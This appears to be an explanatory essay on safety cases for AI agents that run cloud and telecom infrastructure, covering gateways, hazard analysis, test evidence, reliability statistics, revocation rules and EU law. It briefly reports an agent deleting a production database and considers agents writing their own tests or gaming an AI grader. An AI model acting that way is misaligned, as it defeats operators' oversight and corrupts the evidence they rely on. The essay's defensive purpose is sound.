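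Limiting how quickly an agent can make changes can prevent a disaster, but it can also slow recovery from one. If 200 servers have received a bad setting and the gateway allows ten corrections every ten minutes, the last servers wait more than three hours. An engineer should be able to raise the limit in such an emergency, but the agent should not.

### Controllers that work against each other

All these limits apply to one action at a time, so several permitted actions can still conflict. Suppose an AI data centre is close to its power limit. A power controller slows the chips down. Responses take longer, so the autoscaler starts more copies of the model on idle chips. Power use rises again, and the controller slows the chips further. Both programs follow their rules, and a gateway that checked each step separately would allow them all.

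A lock prevents two programs from changing the same setting, such as a radio cell's transmit power, at once. It does not help if one program changes the tilt of a cell's antenna while another changes the signal level at which phones switch to the next cell. These are different settings, but both move the boundary between the two cells. The operator has to give one program responsibility for the boundary, or record which settings affect the same outcome and lock them together. Simulating the programs together can reveal some of these shared effects beforehand.

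Timing can also keep controllers from interfering with each other. If an autoscaler needs five minutes to settle after a change in load, an agent that judges its own repair after two minutes may mistake the effects of the autoscaler's adjustments for effects of the repair. Waiting ten minutes would give a clearer result but leave a failed repair in place for longer.

Agents commonly conflict with the software that deploys services. Kubernetes, a widely used example, continually compares the running system with a declared configuration and corrects any difference. Suppose the configuration calls for six copies of a service, and an agent directly stops two faulty ones. Kubernetes starts two replacements, the agent stops those as well, and the cycle continues. To avoid this, the agent should change the declared number to four and let Kubernetes stop the extra copies. If an autoscaler also controls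 that number, the agent has to change the autoscaler's minimum or pause the autoscaler, which may otherwise set the number back to six.

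## Evidence needed before deployment

Even with all these limits in place, an operator may still not know whether a particular agent is ready to act alone. To decide, the operator needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case can cover a single permission, such as "this agent may restart stateless services in one region without approval". A stateless service keeps no data of its own between requests, so any copy can take over from any other.

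### A claim narrow enough to test

Nobody could test the claim "this agent is safe". As the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out, no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. For the restart permission, an operator might write the following, with invented numbers:

- Claim: fewer than one in 1,000 of the agent's restarts will do harm, with 95% confidence.
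- Harm: a restart does harm if it pushes a service outside its SLO, loses a customer's work or prolongs an incident.
- Context: the permission covers 40 named services in one region, each with at least 20 copies. The gateway lets no more than 5% of a service's copies restart at once. The agent uses one particular version of its model, prompts and tools.

The claim includes a level of confidence because engineers can rarely be certain that a claim about safety or reliability is true (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*). The context excludes databases, where a restart can lose data, and services with only two copies, where a restart removes half the capacity.

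### Finding the hazards

The operator then needs a list of the ways in which a restart could do harm. Engineers who ask only which component might break would miss retry storms and other failures in which every part works as designed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at MIT, covers these too. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps:

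1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them. Here, one loss is that customers cannot use a service, and one hazard is that the service has too few working copies for its load.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who can command what and what feedback comes back. The agent sends requests to the gateway, the gateway instructs the deployment software, and health checks report on the copies.
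3. Find the unsafe control actions. These are commands, or missing commands, that would lead to a hazard in a particular context under worst-case conditions.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

The handbook gives four ways in which an action can be unsafe. The table applies them to the restart permission.

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
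| Not taken | A copy hangs, the agent does nothing, and the engineers assume it is dealing with the problem | Alert an engineer if the problem lasts ten minutes |
| Taken wrongly | The agent restarts a service that has begun to hold unsaved orders in memory | Service owners confirm that each service on the list is still stateless |
| Taken wrongly | The agent restarts copies of an overloaded service, so the others receive even more traffic | The gateway checks spare capacity first |
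| Taken too early, too late or out of order | The agent restarts a second copy before the first is ready | The gateway waits until each copy can serve customers |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops halfway through the copies, or keeps restarting the same ones because the alert has not cleared | The gateway reports unfinished restarts and allows each copy two an hour |

The last category applies only to actions that continue over time, such as braking an aircraft. A rolling restart is one of these, because it restarts the copies one after another and can stop too soon. Restarting a single copy is one command, so the category does not apply to it.

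An example from Google shows why the fourth step matters. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss describe a program that lowers a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than its quota. Lowering the quota below what the service needs would be unsafe. Analysts using STPA look for four kinds of explanation: the program behaves wrongly, it receives incorrect feedback or no feedback, its command never arrives, or the system it controls behaves wrongly.

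The weakness was in the program's feedback, although Google's engineers had paid most attention to its calculations. In 2021, the program received wrong usage figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The change was held for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody was told it was pending. When it took effect, it caused a significant outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe this case with hindsight, but they report that STPA has found hundreds of scenarios in Google's systems before they caused an outage.

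The restart agent could have the same weakness. Suppose a copy reports that it is healthy ten seconds after restarting, but needs a full minute before it can serve customers. An agent that waits for each "healthy" signal would start a new restart every ten seconds, so six copies would be out of service at once. In a service with 20 copies, that is 30%, which exceeds the 5% limit. The gateway would not prevent this if it relied on the same health check.

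STPA does not estimate how likely these events are, and it can miss hazards that involve something left out of the control structure. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) states that STPA is also useful for systems already in operation, so an operator can repeat the analysis as the system changes.

### Grades of evidence and a ladder of tests

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence from E0 (an untested idea) to E4 (a controlled comparison in production). They also arrange tests on a ladder, each rung more realistic and usually riskier than the one below. The table applies both scales to the restart agent. Its grades are approximate because the survey does not assign one to every rung.

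| Rung | Test of the restart agent | Grade | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The operator has only a design | E0 (concept) | Whether the agent works |
| Static data | The agent diagnoses faults from a saved set of test data | E1 (benchmark) | How it copes when the system changes during an investigation |
| Replay | The agent works through records of the region's past incidents | E2 (production replay) | What would have happened if it had chosen a different action |
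| Sandbox | The agent restarts services in a test system with injected faults | E1 (benchmark) | Whether real faults and traffic would be similar |
| Shadow mode | The agent investigates live alerts and records what it would do, while engineers act | E3 (deployment or user study) | What its own restarts would have done |
| Limited production | The agent restarts a few real services, and the operator compares the results with those of similar services | E4 (controlled outcome) | How it would do with other services, or in very rare events |

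The grades and the rungs are ordered slightly differently. A sandbox is above replay on the ladder because the agent can act in it, but Zhao and colleagues give most sandbox results an E1 because the faults are artificial. Deployment alone is not enough for an E4. If an agent has restarted services for a year but nobody has compared the outcomes, the evidence is only E3, which shows that people use the agent but not that it helps. The survey found one E4 result, for Azure's Narya.

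Its main rule is that a claim may not rise above the highest rung tested. If the restart agent repairs 95% of the faults in a sandbox, the operator may claim that it can repair injected faults, but not that it is safe in production. The rule applies separately to each part of a system. One tool at Microsoft collected evidence automatically in production, but its developers used past incidents to test the language model that made the diagnoses. The collector's record in production is therefore not evidence of the quality of those diagnoses.

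Shadow mode is the last stage at which the agent cannot harm customers. Suppose it proposes 200 restarts in a month. In 120 cases the engineers restart the same service, in 50 they do something else, and in 30 they do nothing and the alert clears by itself. The 30 cases are good evidence that the agent would sometimes act needlessly. The 50 disagreements need investigation, because either the agent or the engineers could be right. Even the 120 matching cases are weak evidence of how the agent's own restarts would have turned out, since the engineers may have waited for a better moment or checked something that the agent didn't.

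### What 3,000 clean restarts would show

The operator could eventually let the agent restart services for real and count how many restarts do harm. Suppose each restart has the same probability p of doing harm, whatever happened in the others. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same model for software failures. The chance that n restarts in a row do no harm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

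(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. The table shows how long the test would take if the agent made 20 restarts a day.

| Rate to rule out | Clean restarts needed | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
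| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 411 years |

This test would also fail many good agents. An agent that does harm once in 5,000 restarts is five times better than the claim requires, but it has a 45% chance of at least one harmful restart in 3,000. The operator could instead plan from the outset for about 4,700 restarts and allow one harmful restart. That would give the same confidence in the claim, and this agent would pass about 75% of the time.

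Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, look at the same problem from the point of view of someone who wants to predict what happens next. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run without failure for a time t₀, the probability that it will run without failure for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After five clean months, the restart agent therefore has an even chance of another five clean months. Its chance of another five clean years is 5/65, or about 8%. An observer who already had good reasons to trust the agent could be more optimistic, but would have to justify those reasons separately.

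### Disasters too rare to count

A clean record provides much less evidence about rare disasters. Suppose an ordinary harmful restart loses 100 orders and happens once in 1,000 restarts, for an average loss of 0.1 orders per restart. Suppose the agent also has a flaw that, once in a million restarts, brings down the whole region and loses ten million orders. The average loss from this flaw is ten orders per restart, 100 times as much. Yet an agent with this flaw has a 99.7% chance of completing 3,000 restarts without triggering it.

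Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy would have to run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed once, and even 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce a failure. The problem also affects more ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

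Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make decisions rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing that would otherwise take a million years takes 16 days. A restart agent makes few decisions, so a simulator could test it on thousands of incidents a day.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests practical. They add that confidence is now limited by whether the test software works properly and can reliably tell right results from wrong ones. For example, a simulator that doesn't represent customers' retries will never show a restart causing a retry storm, however many times it is run.

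Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, although others often attribute one to them. They think the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owner can afford to collect.

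For the restart agent, the practical solution is to have the gateway prevent the disaster. If the gateway keeps 95% of every service's copies running, no mistake by the agent can stop them all by restarting them. The operator then has to show that the gateway works, which is easier than showing that the agent won't make such a mistake.

### Trials that count for less

The 3/n rule assumes that every restart comes from the same agent, is independent of the others and is typical of later use, and each of these assumptions is doubtful.

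*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) points out that an agent may respond differently to identical inputs because of random sampling, a different context or a model update. The formula already accounts for random sampling, but a model update invalidates the count because it may change the probability of failure. If the operator changes the model every two months, the agent makes only about 1,200 restarts on each version, so a record with no failures can show only that the probability of failure is below about one in 400.

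A faulty fix can make software worse by any amount, so Littlewood and Strigini are wary of testing small updates less, though operators may reasonably feel that less is needed. They also give a formula for how much past success should count. If an observer starts with no opinion and has seen n successes in n attempts, the expected probability of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four safe updates in a row, that is 5/6, so the observer should still expect a one-in-six chance that the fifth is unsafe.

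Restarts in the same incident are not independent. Suppose the agent makes 3,000 restarts across 60 incidents, with 50 in each. If it misjudges an incident, most of that incident's restarts may be harmful. The operator then has closer to 60 trials than 3,000, and can rule out only rates above about one bad incident in 20.

Selective records can also overstate an agent's reliability. While engineers still approve each restart, they remove some of the bad proposals. If they rejected 30 proposals while approving 3,000 restarts that went cleanly, the results should include those 30, because nobody will reject such proposals once the agent acts alone. Handing every hard incident to an engineer also improves an agent's record, so Zhao and colleagues want developers to report how many incidents an agent could have attempted as well as how many it did. Five months of results that include no holiday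 sale are also poor evidence of how the agent behaves under peak load.

### How Google tests its agents

Google's evaluation system deals with some of these problems. As Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe it, software reconstructs what engineers did in each incident from chat messages, notes and typed commands. The resulting test cases have labels of three qualities:

- Bronze labels come from automatic rules.
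- Silver labels also come from software, but Google checks their reliability against gold labels and requires a minimum quality.
- Gold labels have a human expert's confirmation.

Imperfect labels distort an agent's score. Suppose an agent chooses the right remedy in 95% of incidents, but 10% of the bronze labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the agent will agree with the label only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9). If the agent and the labelling software make the same mistakes, the score can be too high. Google has experts check a varied sample of incidents and uses the results to estimate the difference between the measured score and the true one.

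Google tests its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and ordinary software checks whether the final action matches the gold answer. An agent may act without approval on a given type of incident only after sustaining a statistically significant success rate against gold labels. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not give the required rate or the number of incidents.

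Using recent incidents keeps the tests close to current conditions, and running them nightly can quickly show that an update has made an agent worse. But because the tests replay past incidents, a match with the gold answer shows only that the agent chose the same remedy as the engineers. It does not show that the agent would have restored service or that no better remedy existed. Nightly runs also add fewer independent trials than the number of runs suggests, because consecutive nights may use many of the same incidents.

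The gold labels may also be influenced by software suggestions. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests which action mitigated it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This saves work, but a tired engineer may accept a plausible wrong answer, just as Claude Code's users approve almost every request.

Using one language model to grade another has a similar weakness. If both learned from similar data, the grader may accept the agent's mistakes as correct. Occasional grading errors also matter when harm is rare. A grader with the 5% error rate of SREGym's would misjudge about 150 of 3,000 cases, while an agent that only just met the claim would do harm in about three. Google avoids part of this problem by not leaving the final action to the grader's judgement. But the grader also writes up the agent's failures and proposes improvements, so an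 agent could gradually get better grades without getting better at repairs.

### Putting the case together

The operator can now connect the claim to its evidence. A good safety case also lists defeaters, the facts that would undermine each part of the argument.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent seldom chooses a harmful restart | Replay, shadow mode and 3,000 real restarts | Engineers rejected the worst proposals |
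| A harmful restart affects few copies | Tests that ask the gateway for forbidden restarts | The gateway relies on a misleading health check |
| Engineers can notice harm and stop it | Drills with an agent that deliberately makes mistakes | The harm does not trigger an alarm |
| The agent has not influenced the evidence | Records of what it can read and change | The agent wrote some of the tests |

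The last row matters most for agents that also write software. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out part of a safety case that treats tests written by the agent as a defeater (a reason to doubt the case), because the agent produced evidence about itself. It suggests keeping a register of everything the agent has contributed to the evidence and checking each item independently. The safety case must also be outside the agent's permissions, and the operator must enforce and monitor this restriction as well as state it.

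### When the permission ends

A safety case describes the system at one moment. Zhao and colleagues treat any increase in an agent's authority as reversible and want the operator to withdraw it when the evidence, the tools or the operating conditions change materially. The agent then returns to shadow mode until new tests justify restoring the permission. For the restart permission, the operator might set these conditions in advance:

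| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A restart does harm | Require approval for all restarts until engineers know why |
| The model, prompts or tools change | Return to shadow mode and repeat the tests |
| A service starts to store data, or falls below 20 copies | Remove that service from the list |
| Part of the telemetry goes missing | Require approval until it returns |
| Engineers reverse more than 2% of restarts in a week | Return to shadow mode |
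| Ninety days pass without a review | End the permission |

Several of these conditions have nothing to do with the agent, so its authority can become inappropriate even if the agent has not changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point and proposes reducing authority as the evidence weakens and restoring it as the evidence strengthens again, up to a limit set by the responsible person or organisation.

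The gateway should enforce as many of these conditions as possible, because people may forget a rule that exists only in a document. For example, it can compare the model's version number with the one in the safety case and require approval if they differ.

Continued monitoring also partly compensates for weaknesses in the original statistics. If an unnoticed change raised the harm rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the first harmful restart would come after about 100 restarts, or five days, on average. The operator would soon learn of the problem, provided each mistake was small and somebody noticed it.

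### Too slow, or only paperwork

Many engineers would object that cloud services change too quickly for this. A team that releases software several times a day cannot wait five months for evidence, and a case written in March may describe a system that no longer exists in June. Teams can also end up collecting documents to satisfy a reviewer without learning anything about the agent.

Safety specialists share some of these worries. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect think that nobody can put a probability on design faults and that demanding one wastes resources and encourages self-delusion. Those practitioners would prefer better working methods without numbers. Littlewood and Strigini reply that nobody can tell which methods are better without asking how often the resulting systems fail. They also criticise certification schemes that reward compliance, because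 these give companies little reason to find out what works.

Keeping each permission narrow is the best answer to the complaint about speed. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that STPA took engineer-weeks for each of some of Google's most complex systems, and one permission to restart services is far simpler, so its analysis need not take long. The claim can also be less demanding if the possible harm is small. If the gateway limits a bad restart to a few failed requests, the operator might accept one bad restart in 100, which takes 300 restarts, or 15 days, to demonstrate. The agent can do useful work during those 15 days, with an engineer approving each restart. If the operator later withdraws the permission, the agent returns to asking for approval before each restart.

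Revocation conditions also help to distinguish a working safety case from paperwork. A safety case is a safeguard only if some test result or change in the system could alter what the agent may do, as when the telemetry fails and the gateway starts requiring approval.

A drawback of narrow permissions is that an operator may end up with dozens of them. Many can share the evidence about the gateway, but an operator who makes the case for each permission separately can miss how they interact. Restarting 5% of a service's copies may be harmless under normal conditions but harmful just after another agent has drained a neighbouring site and sent its traffic to the same service. The operator therefore has to reopen the case for the first permission before granting the second.

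## Legal duties and standards

An operator may choose to prepare a safety case, but some laws require evidence before an AI system runs infrastructure. The "high-risk" rules in the European Union's AI Act are the most detailed. They will probably cover few of the agents described so far, because the Act's test for infrastructure concerns physical danger, and most outages endanger no one. Other EU laws apply to outages whatever their cause, but they mainly cover an organisation's general risk management and what it must report afterwards.

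### When software counts as a safety component

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 2 includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

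- Its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, determines its intended purpose. According to a recital (an explanatory note at the start of an EU law), a system meant solely for automation, performance optimisation or service efficiency has no safety function. An older recital, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity.

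The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) follow this narrow reading. They list six safety functions: detecting danger, detecting the need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting it, mitigating its consequences, and supervising another safety system. They exclude AI used solely for cybersecurity.

The guidelines also limit the category to systems used by organisations that an EU country has designated as critical entities. These can include cloud, data-centre, DNS and telecom providers. The same program could therefore be high-risk in one data centre but not in another. An operator that wants to keep its designation secret can make compliance a condition of purchase.

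The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and they acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, two months before the new definition became law, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called it a draft in mid-November.

### A cooling controller, a routing agent and a diagnostic assistant

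Suppose a controller adjusts a data centre's cooling to save energy, while a separate conventional system keeps temperatures within safe limits. The controller is probably not high-risk, because its purpose is optimisation and the European Commission takes independent backups into account. If it also shuts equipment down when overheating threatens to start a fire, it has a safety function and would resemble the Commission's example of a high-risk system, fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre.

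A controller that only saves energy but has no independent system to back it up is difficult to classify. If it fails, heat could damage the servers, which are property, so it may meet the second part of the new definition. The draft guidelines would exclude it because it has no safety function. Only the definition is law, so a provider would be taking a risk by relying on the guidelines alone.

A routing agent that moves traffic away from failed links is probably not a safety component. The European Commission excludes network optimisation and load prediction, and says that affecting the availability of services is not enough to qualify. An agent could therefore cause an outage as large as Facebook's without being a safety component. The answer is less clear if the network carries emergency calls, because someone could die if a call fails. The Commission counts a road-traffic control system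 as high-risk partly because gridlock could delay ambulances, but its examples for digital infrastructure do not mention emergency calls.

A diagnostic assistant that reads telemetry and suggests a cause is probably outside the high-risk category too. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, excludes software that manages trouble tickets. It also excludes a system that warns an electricity control centre of a coming outage, since a false warning would not cause one. But it includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdown procedures. An assistant that advises engineers whether to shut down an overheating server hall might therefore be high-risk.

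These electricity examples are hard to tell apart, because in both cases software detects something unusual and a person decides what to do. The guidelines also state that human involvement cannot change a system's classification. They are inconsistent about redundancy as well. They exclude road-traffic analytics partly because traffic systems can function without it, yet they include a detector of heavy loads on weak bridges that they describe as an extra bridge managers do not need.

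The European Commission treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting a system into several agents does not avoid the rules. If a diagnostic assistant's findings led another agent to trigger an emergency shutdown, the pair would count as one high-risk system. The Act exempts narrow or preparatory tasks, but in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to be of little use here, because directly protecting infrastructure is not a minor supporting task.

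Software not listed in Annex III can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as radio equipment, and that product requires third-party assessment.

### What a high-risk system must satisfy

The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. As adopted in 2024, the Act's main duties for providers include the following:

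- Risk management (Article 9). The provider has to identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until what remains is acceptable. It also has to test the system before sale against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance.
- Human oversight (Article 14). People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
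- Robustness (Article 15). The system has to perform consistently and cope as well as possible with errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Backups and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve this.

The operator must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

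If the restart agent from the safety-case example were high-risk, its list of hazards and its limit of one harmful restart in 1,000 could serve as evidence under Article 9. The Act doesn't set this limit, so the provider chooses one that suits the system's purpose. For infrastructure, the provider also assesses its own compliance. According to the European Parliament and Council, biometrics is currently the only Annex III area that involves outside assessors.

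Technical standards could make these general duties more precise. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and that the rest were still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard yet for showing that human oversight or robustness is good enough.

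Many early systems may avoid the duties for some time. The European Parliament and Council exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. How long operational agents stay exempt depends largely on whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change. If it does, most agents would lose the exemption within months; otherwise, an agent launched in November 2027 could keep it for years.

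### Whether Article 14 requires approval for each action

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can understand a high-risk system's limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. It does not generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight must also suit the system's level of autonomy, a requirement that would make little sense if every action needed approval.

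The strongest evidence for this reading is an exception in the same article. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for infrastructure if they had wanted each action to be approved.

A stop button may still not be enough, because oversight has to be effective. The agent at PocketOS deleted a production database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to notice and press a button. If a high-risk system could do something similar, its provider would find it hard to argue that people could oversee it effectively, unless it delayed deletions or required approval for them. For a reversible change that takes several minutes, monitoring and a working stop button may be enough.

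Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias. A provider that asks engineers to approve hundreds of small steps may therefore comply less well than one that asks them about a few important ones.

### Who answers for an outage

NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive from 2022, covers cloud, data-centre and telecom providers, among others. It counts any event that compromises the availability of a service as an incident, so an outage caused by an operator's own agent qualifies even without an attacker. The operator must take measures to manage risks to its systems, including risks from suppliers. Its senior managers must approve and oversee these measures. They can be liable if the organisation fails to take them, though an outage does not by itself prove such a failure.

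Under the detailed EU rules for cloud providers, an incident is significant if, for example, a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. Suppose an agent's routing change takes a cloud service down at 10 am on Monday, and at 10.30 the provider recognises the incident is significant. It must send the authorities an early warning by 10.30 on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 10.30 on Thursday. It must also submit a final report, including the likely root cause, within a month of that notification.

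For banks, insurers and other financial firms, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) replaces these duties. A firm's management bears ultimate responsibility for its technology risks, and the firm remains fully responsible for complying with DORA when it buys services from others. If a cloud provider's agent drains traffic from the wrong site and stops a bank's payments, the bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The bank may pay another company to file the report, but it remains responsible for the reporting.

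DORA also comes closest to regulating an agent's individual changes. Financial firms must make sure that all changes to their technology are recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled way. More detailed rules require the people or teams who approve changes to be independent of those who develop and implement them. Firms may base their procedures on risk, so approving a category of small repairs in advance might satisfy this requirement. Letting an agent propose, approve and carry out its own change probably would not.

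DORA's reporting form for major incidents lists broad classes of root cause, including human error, process failure and system failure. A case like Amazon's dispute over Kiro could fit all three, so supervisors may find it hard to count outages caused by agents.

If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the AI Act separately requires the provider to report it within two days.

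### Guidance and technical standards

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. They advise operators to keep people involved in important decisions, build in ways for systems to fail safely, and not leave safety decisions to language models. The guidance applies more directly to a controller for data centre cooling than to an agent that restarts web services.

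Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends limiting the tools and data an agent can access and requiring human approval at set checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action.

Telecom standards deal more with how automated systems fit together. ETSI, a European standards body, specifies how to manage and coordinate closed loops. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) recommends a design for machine learning in networks that includes a sandbox, where operators can test a model before it affects live traffic. 3GPP, which writes mobile network specifications, covers testing and deploying machine-learning models. A product can follow these specifications and still select poor repairs. TM Forum's autonomy levels are also voluntary.

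| Rule or guidance | Status | Evidence needed before an agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | Tests against thresholds that the provider chooses |
| Commission's draft guidelines | Not binding | None; they explain which systems are high-risk |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law | General risk management, with nothing specific to agents |
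| DORA | Binding on financial firms since January 2025 | Testing and approval of changes |
| CISA and partners | Voluntary | Testing and safeguards recommended |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Testing and limits on agents recommended |
| ETSI, ITU and 3GPP specifications | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | Some describe how to test models, but not how safe they must be |

### What none of these rules requires

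None of these rules sets a maximum rate of harmful actions for an agent that runs infrastructure. For systems outside the high-risk category, none specifically requires the operator to measure that rate before letting the agent act alone. A cloud provider could let an agent restart databases without first testing the agent in shadow mode or getting an outside review of the gateway. A regulator might later decide that this was poor risk management under NIS2, but probably only after an outage drew attention to it.

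The reporting rules do not fill the gap, because they cover only serious incidents. If an agent made 10,000 changes in a year and 400 were needless but caused no major outage, the operator would not have to report any of them. If one more change did cause a major outage, the regulator would receive a report on that change but not the total number of changes, which it would need to calculate how often the agent does harm.
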